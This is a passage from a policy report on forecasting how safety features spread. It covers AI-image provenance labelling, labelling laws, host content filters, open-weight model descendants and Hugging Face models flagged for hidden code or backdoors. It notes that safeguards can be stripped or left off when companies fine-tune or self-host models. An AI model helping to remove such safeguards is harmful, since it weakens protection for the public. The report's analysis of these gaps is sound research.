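Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to an image whose data had changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. The share had doubled from 0.10% in early June, but the number of images rose only from five to 15, so a few images on one or two sites could have caused the increase.

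The crawl's 0.22% is not comparable with the audits' 33% or 61%, so it does not show that news sites do far worse than social platforms. The auditors started with files they knew were AI-made, nearly all of which had a signal in September, and checked whether the platform told viewers. The crawler collects whatever images news sites publish, most of which are presumably ordinary photographs from cameras that never attached credentials. In the coverage formula, the audits mainly measure what happens after marking, while the crawl measures marking and survival together, mostly for a different kind of picture.

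The crawl also can't show whether a photograph lacks a manifest because the camera never made one or because the newspaper's software deleted it. To find out, somebody would have to follow signed photographs from the camera to the published page. The crawler checks only the file, not what the website displays, so finding a manifest doesn't show that readers see any sign of it.

### Counts without a denominator

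Platforms tend to report how many labels they have applied. C2PA (2026) announced in July 2026, when TikTok joined its steering committee, that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines content credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators added, so it doesn't show how many came from credentials.

TikTok's count of labelled content doesn't show what share of the platform's AI-made content is labelled, because nobody outside TikTok knows how much of it there is. If there were 4 billion pieces, the share would be 75%. If there were 30 billion, it would be 10%. Both calculations assume that every label is correct, but a platform could raise its count by wrongly labelling human work.

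A platform can label more AI-made content while the share it labels falls. If its labels double from 1 billion to 2 billion while AI-made content grows from 2 billion pieces to 8 billion, the company can truthfully report that it has labelled twice as much, but coverage has fallen from 50% to 25%.

A public EU database of moderation decisions does not solve this problem, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions on the four platforms they studied. Instagram tagged about 9% of its entries as concerning synthetic media, but practically all of those decisions were to remove or demote a post, not to label it.

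Outside auditors could in principle estimate the denominator themselves. They could draw a random sample of posts, identify the AI-made ones and count the labels, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did for their chosen search terms. But people and software both struggle to recognise good fakes, so the auditors' count of AI-made posts will usually be too low.

### Laws that apply to platforms

China has required platforms to label AI-made content since 1 September 2025. A platform must check each upload for the hidden metadata that Chinese AI services have to add, and label the post as AI-generated if it finds any. If the only evidence is the user's statement that the post is AI-made, the label says "possibly" AI-generated. If the platform has only other evidence, the label says "suspected". In all three cases, the platform must also add its own metadata to the file, according to Inside Privacy,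 a legal blog. Many Western platforms delete such metadata.

The large companies responded quickly, at least formally. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Douyin, Xiaohongshu (Rednote) and several AI developers had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a guesthouse owner whose old friends asked him for loans after seeing his AI-made video of a new Maybach. He believed the video would have fooled nobody a month later, once the rules applied.

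Independent evidence is less encouraging. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reviewed the first ten months of China's labelling rules and found that many obviously AI-made videos on Rednote and WeChat still had no labels in June 2026. Users can easily remove the metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible marks. Without metadata, platforms rely on software that guesses whether content is AI-made. Commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly changed.

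Platforms' guesses about which posts are AI-generated also harm people who don't use AI. Rednote and Weibo users complain of AI labels on text they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that they made it. The rules set no minimum accuracy for detection, so platforms can choose whether to risk missing more AI content or mislabeling more human work.

None of these accounts includes labelling rates from both before and after September 2025, so the size of the effect is unknown. Official figures have the same weakness as TikTok's. One Chinese campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, but not all of it was unlabelled AI material, and people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day.

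In the EU, Article 50 requires AI companies to mark AI-generated content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them. Guidance on elections also recommends that labels stay on when users reshare a post, but the download test suggests that most platforms don't write their labels into the file.

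California will have a firmer rule from 1 January 2027, when AB 853, an October 2025 amendment, extends its AI Transparency Act to large platforms. The act has applied to AI companies since August 2026. Platforms will have to detect and disclose provenance data, as AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarises, and let users inspect it. They must also avoid knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, to the extent technically feasible, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*. The rules cover social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users.

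The original law had a gap similar to the mismatch between Meta AI and LinkedIn. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), platforms would have to read data only if it was in a standard format, but AI companies did not have to use one. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that AI companies' hidden marks must now follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards. This may not fully solve the problem, since Google and OpenAI both followed C2PA in March and Pinterest could still read data from only one of them.

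The platform duty may also miss watermarks, which are more durable than credentials. SB 1000 defines provenance data as information in a format that follows or works with a standards body's specification. C2PA credentials clearly qualify, but a company's own watermark might not. If it doesn't, a platform could comply while ignoring the watermark in a screenshot that has lost its credentials. The ban on stripping provenance data should still help when files move from one platform to another.

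The platform duty's effect can't be observed directly before January. Instagram's improvement between March and September 2026 could be early compliance, but bad publicity from Indicator's audits and the EU's expectations are also plausible reasons. The penalty is small for a company of Instagram's size. TechInformed reports that it is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so a single failure lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

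## Safeguards built into AI models: what downstream products inherit

The protections that keep a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon are part of the model or the service that runs it, so they get lost in different ways from a picture's mark, which can disappear when a platform copies the file. A company that builds a product on the model gets some of these protections automatically and can turn others off. If it switches suppliers, it may lose several at once without changing anything its customers can see.

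### Where safeguards sit

A customer might ask a travel company's chatbot, which runs on a rented model, how to poison somebody. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. The cloud host may also run a filter, a separate program that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. The travel company may have added its own check, such as one that keeps the chatbot on the subject of travel. The trained refusal and the host's filter are model-level safeguards, meaning they come with the model or its hosting, whereas the travel company's check exists only if the company decides to add it.

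| Safeguard | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | The developer, or anyone who has a copy of the model and trains it further |
| Filter run by the developer or cloud host | The company that runs it, and customers as far as that company allows |
| Tool added to the app | The app's builder |

A product that loses one layer of safeguards still has some protection, but it can let through many more harmful requests. Suppose the model's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and the host's filter misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of harmful requests get past both. Without the filter, 10% get through, five times as many. The real difference is probably smaller, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past the refusals may also get past the filter.

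### What the hosts switch on

Microsoft's Azure filters content by default. For text models, it checks both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything rated medium severity or worse. For image generators, it also blocks milder material and adds checks on prompts about public figures and on deceptive pictures of political candidates.

The default filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. For two of Meta's Llama models that accept both pictures and text, it checks only the text. Microsoft also says that filtering isn't available for certain types of model that customers pay for by usage.

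Customers can change the filter thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, only "managed customers" could apply, and nobody could become one at the time (Microsoft). Approval may therefore have been very hard to get, at least for a while.

The thresholds are also easy to misread because Microsoft's current guide appears to reverse their labels. It describes "low" as the least restrictive setting, though it flags everything from low severity upwards, and "high" as the most restrictive, though it flags only the worst content. A builder who relied on these descriptions could weaken the filter while trying to strengthen it.

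Inheritance is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as a search engine or a company database. An agent built in Microsoft's agent service inherits the filter settings of its underlying model unless the builder gives the agent its own settings, which replace the model's completely. In Microsoft's example, the model's inputs and outputs are checked for violence at one level of strictness, but the agent's builder sets a different level for both, so the agent's level applies. Nothing scans the messages between the agent and its tools, because the builder didn't ask for that. Someone who audited only the model's settings would therefore be wrong about which filters apply to the agent.

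Google has made nearly the opposite choice about filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters in the Gemini API are off by default because of "the model's inherent safety". They cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes a second layer that customers cannot change, which protects against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows that customers of its cloud service can also set the adjustable filters at several levels or turn them off.

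A survey that covered only whether a content filter was on by default would score Azure as protected and Gemini as unprotected. That would be unfair to Google, which relies more on training and on its fixed protections. But Google's confidence in its model is not independent evidence that the filters are unnecessary. Finding out which service lets more harmful material through would require sending the same requests to both.

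A company that sells another company's model doesn't always control the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates Claude even when customers buy it through Microsoft and it runs on Microsoft's hardware. Anthropic's safety systems can flag content and keep it for Anthropic to review. Microsoft says that its filter covers the models "sold by Azure", so the filter may not apply after a customer switches from a GPT model to Claude on the same platform.

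Other safeguards are optional from the start. OpenAI launched its moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, as a service that developers have to call themselves. Amazon launched Guardrails for Bedrock, its platform for renting models, as a feature that customers set up and attach to their applications. UiPath (2026), which sells software for building automated agents, announced a harmful-content check in May that builders can enable in an agent's settings. The check runs on Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft's default filter also uses, so one supplier's safeguard can be on by default in one product and optional in another.

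| Service | Safeguard | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Filter for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm | On | Any customer can adjust it, but only approved ones can turn it off |
| Gemini API | Core protections against severe harms | On | No customer |
| Gemini API | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual and dangerous content | Off | The app's builder |
| UiPath agents | Harmful-content check | Off | The agent's builder |

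Large customers can add their own defaults. Microsoft lets a company require minimum safeguards for all the models its staff deploy under one Azure account. Most users don't have permission to create such a policy, presumably so that individual developers can't change the minimum.

### Open-weight models and their descendants

The supplier of an open-weight model loses control over most of these safeguards on release. Microsoft can put its filter around a Llama model that it hosts, but someone who downloads the same model and runs it on their own server gets only the trained behaviour. Later training can weaken that too, deliberately or not.

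Altered models received about two-fifths of downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned with examples of the desired answers, 16% to models trained further on general data, and 4% to compressed copies.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to see what these descendants keep. One version of IBM's Granite model, for example, had 146 descendants. Five of its 18 direct children were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but the family reached five generations.

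Licences are the closest thing to a safeguard in these records, because some prohibit harmful uses. The child model had a different licence from its parent in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. If each step in a chain independently kept the licence 85% of the time, about 61% of models would still have the original one after three steps, though real chains may not follow this pattern.

The licence changes also tended to go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences that fitted 84% of the changes, running broadly from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. Gemma descendants that had a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.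 Some of these changes may break the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

Among all downloads, however, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing ones that allow open use. Both findings can be true if suppliers are attaching more conditions to popular models while the people who adapt those models drop some of the conditions. In that case, a forecaster who looked only at the conditions in suppliers' licences would overestimate how many users see them.

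Derived models also come with less documentation. On average, the parent's model card, the page that describes a model's uses and risks, was about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing words such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), which suggests that the software people use to make them also writes the cards. If so, the makers of a few popular tools could probably preserve more safety information by having their software copy the parent's warnings than by asking thousands of developers to do it.

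This fits another finding from the study, that two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more similar records than a parent and child did. The changes therefore weren't random. Developers who adapt a model tend to make the same changes.

None of these traits shows whether a derived model still refuses harmful requests. A model might have kept or lost every refusal, whatever its licence or the length of its card. The records show that the ten largest families grew along S-curves. Improving the safeguards in a new release does nothing for the descendants of the old one, so a developer's earlier decisions about safeguards can last a long time.

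### How flagged models spread

Security flaws give a rough idea of how far an unwanted trait can spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as of January 2026. Loading some of these models could run hidden code. Others had a backdoor, a hidden change that produces manipulated answers to particular inputs.

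| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The 22.1% overstates the danger somewhat, because a reference in code doesn't mean that a product uses the model. The most frequently referenced flagged model was one Hugging Face made for automated software tests. The other figures could be too low, since the study covered only public code and apps, and companies keep most of their code private.

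One small model that classifies the sentiment of a text had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects on GitHub, although the database had flagged its file format as able to run hidden code. Of the 24 models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to a safer format, and the rest kept the old one. Most developers apparently keep whatever file format they receive as long as it works, so a safe format would probably have spread just as easily.

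Of the 419 fine-tuned models in the whole study, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged. This isn't a reliable inheritance rate, because unscanned models can't be flagged, and most of the 24 in the example had never been scanned. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Either most of the flaws arose further down the chain or the scanners missed the parents.

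Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 817 projects used the flagged models. In the recurring patterns they extracted from the code, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or whether it was safe to load. Some developers had explicitly allowed the download to run its own code. The flagged flaws are in the model files, and a model with one may still refuse harmful requests. But if developers don't act on a public warning about hidden code, probably few of them test whether a model still refuses such requests after fine-tuning.

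### When a company changes supplier

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the trend to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three of the companies told investigators.

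Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

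A company that replaces a rented model with a downloaded one loses the host's filter and monitoring, and has to build its own if it wants them. It also inherits the refusals that a different developer chose to train. These three companies may well have added good filters, but the decision would have been theirs, whereas a supplier might previously have made it for them. Their customers could not easily tell whether the filters were there.

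A survey of spending on models, like a16z's, can also miss this change, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The coverage formula would then give the downloaded model too little weight, and a forecast based on the defaults of the best-paid suppliers would be too high.

Two committee chairs want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists these restrictions among their report's 12 recommendations, along with an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Companies don't have to follow the recommendations.

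A ban based on a model's origin would not by itself restore the missing filter. A federal contractor could comply by replacing Qwen with an American model, also downloaded and run on its own servers, and the new product would still lack a host's filter. The bill of materials would be more useful for forecasting because it would reveal cases like Composer 2, but it would need to record filters and settings as well as models to show which safeguards a product has.

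The chairs compare the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports that comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Software like this can change supplier much faster than a phone network can, so its safeguards can disappear or return just as fast.

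The chairs' strongest official evidence on whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards is a NIST finding about capability. They report that NIST identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, but such a model could still refuse most harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that refusals offer little protection in this case, because somebody could strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If that is right, the quality of the original refusals matters mainly for ordinary companies that don't want to remove them. The problem also wouldn't be specific to Chinese models, since anyone can modify an American open-weight model too.

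### What nobody has measured

No one seems to have published the share of deployed AI products that have working safeguards. Model hosts document their default settings but not how many customers keep them. Studies of Hugging Face cover licences, model cards and security flaws, and leave out refusals.

Hosts could fill part of this gap from records they presumably already have. Microsoft, for example, could publish the share of requests that pass through its default filter, a modified one or none, and the number of customers it has allowed to turn the filter off. Data on settings wouldn't be enough, though, because a feature can be enabled without working, as often happened with power saving on office computers.

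A better measure would come from sending the same harmful requests to a base model and to products built on it. The share of requests refused by the base model that the product also refuses would be an estimate of pass-through. The test should include harmless requests as well, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If researchers drew n products at random and found that a share p had working safeguards, the 95% margin of error would be about:

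1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 products and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about five percentage points. That would be accurate enough to tell whether most products have working safeguards, which nobody knows now. Drawing the sample is harder because nobody has a complete list of AI products. A sample from an app store would leave out most business software.

Open-weight models are easier to sample because Laufer and colleagues have published family trees showing which models were derived from which. Researchers could pick parent-child pairs at random, send both models the same requests and compare which requests each model refuses. They could then weight the results by downloads, although automated software tests can inflate download counts.

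Outsiders can't test models that companies use only internally. For example, the Qwen model that summarises Airbnb's support calls has no public chat window, so only Airbnb, or an auditor it lets in, could find out what it refuses to do.

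## Building a forecast for AI from these cases

Because there is so little data on AI safeguards, forecasters have to estimate adoption speeds, losses and ceilings from the older cases. The table compares these cases, with empty cells where evidence is missing. Years are counted from a feature's introduction unless the cell gives another starting point, and they describe adoption within a flow, such as new cars or current page loads.

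| Feature | Gatekeepers | Who pays | Who benefits | On by default | Years to 50% of flow | Years to 90% of flow | Pass-through | Ceiling | Mandate or purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | About 20 carmakers | Car buyers | Drivers | Yes | | Up to 25 | | Near 100% | None |
| Stability control | About 20 carmakers | Car buyers | Road users | Yes | | Up to 15 | | Near 100% | Law from 2011 |
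| Rear cameras | About 20 carmakers | Car buyers | People behind the car | Yes | | Up to 19 | | Near 100% | Law in full from 2018 |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | 20 carmakers | Car buyers | Road users | Yes | 2 from pledge | 6 from pledge | 93% | 95–100% | Law from 2029 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | About 20 carmakers | Car buyers | Drivers | Yes | Not reached | Not reached | | 15–35% | None |
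| HTTPS | A few browsers | Website owners | Visitors | No | 2 from free certificates | Under 6 from free certificates | | 95–99% | US agencies only |
| Post-quantum encryption in browsers | 4 companies | Browser and network companies | Users | Yes | 3 | | | | Government target dates, 2030–35 |
| DMARC on popular domains | 2 mail services | Domain owners | Mail recipients | No | Not reached | Not reached | | | US agencies; Gmail and Yahoo rules |
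| DNSSEC in .nl | A few large registrars | Registry and registrars | Users | At some registrars | | Not reached | | About 60% | Dutch public bodies adopt or explain |
| DNSSEC in .com | A few large DNS operators | Domain owners | Users | Rarely | Not reached | Not reached | | | None |
| Energy Star computers | 8 makers at launch | Computer makers | Owners | On federal orders | 2 | 6 | 7% | | Federal purchasing rule, 1993 |
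| Energy Star monitors | | Monitor makers | Owners | On federal orders | 2 | 3 | 76% | About 95% | Federal purchasing rule, 1993 |
| Marks on AI images | 10 surveyed companies with their own models | AI companies | Viewers | At most of the 10 | | | 61% | | EU law from August 2026 |
| Model-level safeguards | | Model hosts | The public | Varies | | | | | |

The times for antilock brakes, stability control and cameras are upper limits, because the records only give a model year by which nearly every new series had the feature. Pass-through also means something different in each row: the share of emergency brakes that drivers had left on, the approximate share of qualifying computers that were asleep, and the share of AI-made test uploads that platforms labelled.

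AEB, HTTPS and Energy Star computers each reached half of the flow about two years after a push for adoption began, and 90% after about six. The push began with the carmakers' pledge for AEB, free certificates for HTTPS and the launch of the label for Energy Star. Carmakers already sold AEB before the pledge, and websites could already buy certificates. These timings describe adoption after a successful push, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how long it will be before one begins.

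### Standards that nobody remembers

The table is also biased towards success. People write histories of standards that caught on, while those that died quietly rarely leave a data series behind. Eleven of the rows are old enough to judge, and seven of those features reached 90% of the flow. If successful features are k times as likely as failures to get into such a table, then:

true odds of success = observed odds / k

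The observed odds of success are 7 to 4, a rate of 64%. If successes are k times as likely as failures to be observed, the true rate is 47% when k is 2 and 30% when k is 4. Nobody knows k, but it is almost certainly above 1.

Leaving out the failures also makes adoption look faster. The median time to reach 90% was six years among the seven features that got there, but it is up to 19 years among all eleven when the other four are counted as "not yet".

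A reference class is safer if it starts from a list made before anyone knew which features would spread. The insurers' institute HLDI made such a list when it began tracking car safety features in 2012, and it later added the headlights whose adoption stalled. Even that list leaves out ideas that never reached a production car.

### A procedure

The cases suggest the following steps for a new feature.

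1. Define the denominator, including the unit, the place, the date and who will do the counting. For 2026, someone could truthfully give 61% (labels on fresh AI-made uploads), 33% (labels on deepfakes in searches for risky topics) or 0.22% (credentials on images that IPTC collected from news sites).
2. List the suppliers and their shares in that unit, with a row for everyone else.
3. Date each supplier's decision, using product plans, standards work and legal deadlines. Where there is no date, give a probability that the decision comes in time.
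4. Estimate pass-through from an end-to-end test. If there isn't one, ask what would stop working for the user if the feature stayed on, as with sleep mode.
5. Choose a reference class by matching who pays, who benefits and who controls the default, and keep the failures in it.
6. Set a ceiling by adding up the shares of suppliers with some reason to adopt, then multiplying by pass-through.
7. State a range and the events that would change it.

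Ceilings can move, which makes that step harder than it looks. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a technology that grows along a logistic curve while related technologies raise its ceiling:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × max(0, Y − y)

Here y is the technology's level of development, u is its ceiling, Y is the combined level of the related technologies, r is the growth rate, and σ sets how strongly the related technologies raise that ceiling. The model is theoretical and describes computing and language models, not safety features. Using it to forecast safety feature coverage would also require capping coverage at 100%.

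Still, something similar happens with AI labels. LinkedIn's score was stuck at 67% in March 2026 because it recognised nothing from Meta. If Meta attached content credentials, as the other two companies do, LinkedIn could score up to 100% without changing anything itself.

### A curve through two audits

Indicator published its audits of platform labels on 23 October 2025 and 18 March 2026, which is 146 days, or 0.40 years, apart. The platforms labelled 33% of posts in the first audit. In the second, the simple average of the five platforms' rates was 46%. To put a logistic curve through these points, it helps to rearrange the formula into a straight line:

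ln(C / (K − C)) = g × (t − t₀)

Once a forecaster picks the ceiling, K, the two audits determine the growth rate, g, and the midpoint date, t₀.

| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ln(C / (K − C)), October 2025 | −0.71 | −0.11 |
| ln(C / (K − C)), March 2026 | −0.16 | 0.65 |
| Growth rate g, per year | 1.37 | 1.91 |
| Forecast for 21 September 2026 | 63% | 59% |
| Forecast for 18 March 2027 | 77% | 65% |

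Both curves fit the audits perfectly. So does a curve with a 50% ceiling, which gives 50% for March 2027. The formula has three unknowns and there are only two measurements, so any ceiling above 46% will fit. Alpay and Alpay find a related problem in their own adoption model, where errors in the two rates become hard to separate if the data miss the early or late period. They recommend measuring in both periods, but someone who needs a forecast now can't wait for the late data.

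The audits also differ too much to give a reliable growth rate. They used different AI tools, and the 33% pools all the posts while the 46% gives each platform equal weight. With the 100% ceiling, the curve would reach 86% in March 2027 if a comparable October figure had been 28%, but 66% if it had been 38%. That 20-point spread is wider than the 12-point gap between the two ceilings.

The 61% result in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September 2026 test falls between the two forecasts for that date, but it is a weak third point for the curve. With only 59 uploads, the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and the test included X but left out LinkedIn and Pinterest. On the three platforms in both the March and September tests, the average rate rose from about 33% to 68%, much faster than either curve, and nearly two-thirds of that rise came from Instagram. The curves were therefore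 about right on the overall rate but missed this jump.

The older cases point to slower growth. AEB went from 50 to 90% in four years after the pledge, which implies a growth rate of about 0.55 a year. At that rate, 46% in March 2026 would become 60% a year later. This is probably too low, because platforms can change their software faster than carmakers can redesign cars, but it is a useful check on a growth rate estimated from five months of data.

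### Listing the decisions instead

A platform's score jumps when it starts to recognise another company's mark, so it makes sense to forecast each platform one generator at a time. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". If he is right, the main uncertainty is what companies will prioritise, and a growth rate is a poor way to describe that.

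Suppose Indicator repeats the March 2026 audit in March 2027, with equal numbers of files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 files in 2026, apparently all from Meta. If by 2027 it also recognises all 70 files from Google and OpenAI, it will label 85 of 105, or 81%. For the other platforms, the forecast starts from their March 2026 scores.

| Platform | March 2026 | With Instagram's known change | Decision to watch for | Score after that decision |
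|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 67% | Read Meta's mark | 90% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 67% | Read Google's version of C2PA | 90% |
| YouTube | 50% | 50% | Read Meta's mark, and Google's more reliably | 90% |
| TikTok | 33% | 33% | Read credentials reliably, and Meta's mark | 90% |
| Instagram | 14% | 81% | Recognise all of Meta's own files | 90% |
| Average | 46% | 60% | | 90% |

The last column stops at 90% because some files will lose their marks on the way in.

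The next input is the chance that each platform makes its decision by March. Large platforms have a reason to hurry because California's rules on showing provenance data bind them from 1 January 2027. Michelle (2026), in *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content*, reported that platforms were already increasing their scrutiny of AI-made posts in August. YouTube also has a technical advantage because it could in principle recognise an OpenAI picture that has lost its metadata. OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images since the March audit, and Google owns YouTube.

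There are also reasons for doubt. March is only eleven weeks after the Californian deadline, and a platform might comply with a small inspection panel that an auditor wouldn't count as a label. A platform may also miss files despite a stated policy of reading credentials. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from an advertising company, lists C2PA metadata among four signals that TikTok combines, yet TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files in September.

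A 50% chance for each platform seems a reasonable starting point. The expected average is then 75%, halfway between 60% and 90%. Raising or lowering every probability by ten percentage points moves the expected average by three points.

The range depends on whether the platforms decide separately. If they do, the standard deviation is about 8 points. If one common cause moves them all, the result is either 60% or 90%, not 75%. A common cause is quite plausible, because Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, describes the two sets of marking rules as parts of a coordinated effort, and several platforms are waiting on the same company, Meta.

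Allowing for some backsliding, a fair forecast is 75%, with a range of 55 to 90%. This is close to the 77% from the curve with the 100% ceiling, but it is more useful because it shows which events would change the forecast. If Meta AI started attaching credentials that the platforms could read, LinkedIn, YouTube and TikTok could each gain up to 33 points, which would raise the average by up to 20. If Pinterest started reading Google's files, that would raise it by about 7 at most. A forecaster could update on the day either change was announced, instead of waiting for the next audit to update the curve.

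The 75% applies only to fresh files from three large companies. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on deepfakes in searches for risky topics about half as often as on fresh uploads. If that ratio held, a 75% labeling rate in the audit would mean that roughly 40% of deepfakes in such searches had labels. The gap could narrow if small generators marked their output. Morrison Foerster notes that California's marking law no longer exempts AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. Some gap would remain because some people remove the marks deliberately.

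### How earlier forecasts did

Several forecasting sites have hosted questions about these features, mostly in 2023. Anyone can score the forecasts on resolved questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, was a site that pooled predictions on policy questions. Its question *Will YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, or Twitter enable digital provenance* (2023) asked whether any of those platforms would let users view provenance data on photos or videos that year, and a limited public test would have counted. *Will the New York Times, CBC, or BBC announce that they will* asked whether one of those news organisations would require provenance for everything it published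 in at least one section or region. *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce* (2023) was about labels on posts that AI may have written.

| Question | Forecast of "yes" | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms show provenance in 2023 | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| News organisations require provenance by 31 May 2024 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Platforms label AI-written posts before 1 June 2024 | 10% | No | 0.010 |

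These scores overstate the crowd's skill because they use its last forecast before each question closed, when little time remained for anything to happen. In *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials*, Frick (2023) provides a fairer test, comparing the crowd with policy experts at a seminar in June 2023. On a digital provenance question, apparently the one about platforms, the crowd gave 29% and the experts 42%. The answer was no, so the crowd scored 0.084 and the experts 0.176. Both groups thought provenance would be easy to implement but that companies had little financial incentive to do so. Some of the crowd also mentioned technical problems and competing corporate priorities. The crowd gave lower probabilities than the experts on all six questions in the exercise.

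Metaculus' *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand* asked whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI would each, before July 2024, give users a way to tell if its AI had made a piece of content. The answer was no for all five. The Metaculus community's baseline score was −0.5, where always answering 50% earns zero, so its forecasters apparently did no better than chance.

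All the deadlines in this run of failures fell before the European and Californian marking laws applied, and some of the changes came later, so the failures don't show that forecasters should always bet against change. OpenAI and Anthropic both had public checkers for files by December 2026. The wording of the questions also mattered. By February 2024, Meta was promising to label photorealistic AI images, as Indicator recalls, but the RAND question counted only labels on text.

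The sample is too small to show whether the crowd was well calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. If the RAND forecasts of 3%, 4% and 10% were exactly right and the questions were independent, there was an 84% chance that all three would resolve no. If the true probabilities were three times as high, that chance was still 56%.

One open question shows the trouble a vague denominator can cause. Mantic's *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* displays a question from Manifold, a prediction market, where traders put the chance at 31% in December 2025. The question's creator suggested that detecting more than half of fully AI-generated photos and videos would be enough, and believed that tools at the time already did this. The creator also proposed checking the first 20 items in a social media feed. One trader asked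 whether "half" meant half of what the leading models produce or half of what people see, since a feed could be full of fakes from other models. An unclear result would go to a poll, so traders are partly betting on how other people will read the question.

None of these questions was about a share of files, products or uses. HLDI's car forecasts remain the closest thing to a track record of predicting coverage.

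### Hosted models, downloaded models and old files

AI systems are replaced at different rates. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once. Anthropic extended its text watermark from new Claude models to older ones in about four months, while a feature already on every new car takes a little over two decades to reach 95% of the fleet. For hosted models, when the company decides to add a feature matters far more than how quickly old products are replaced.

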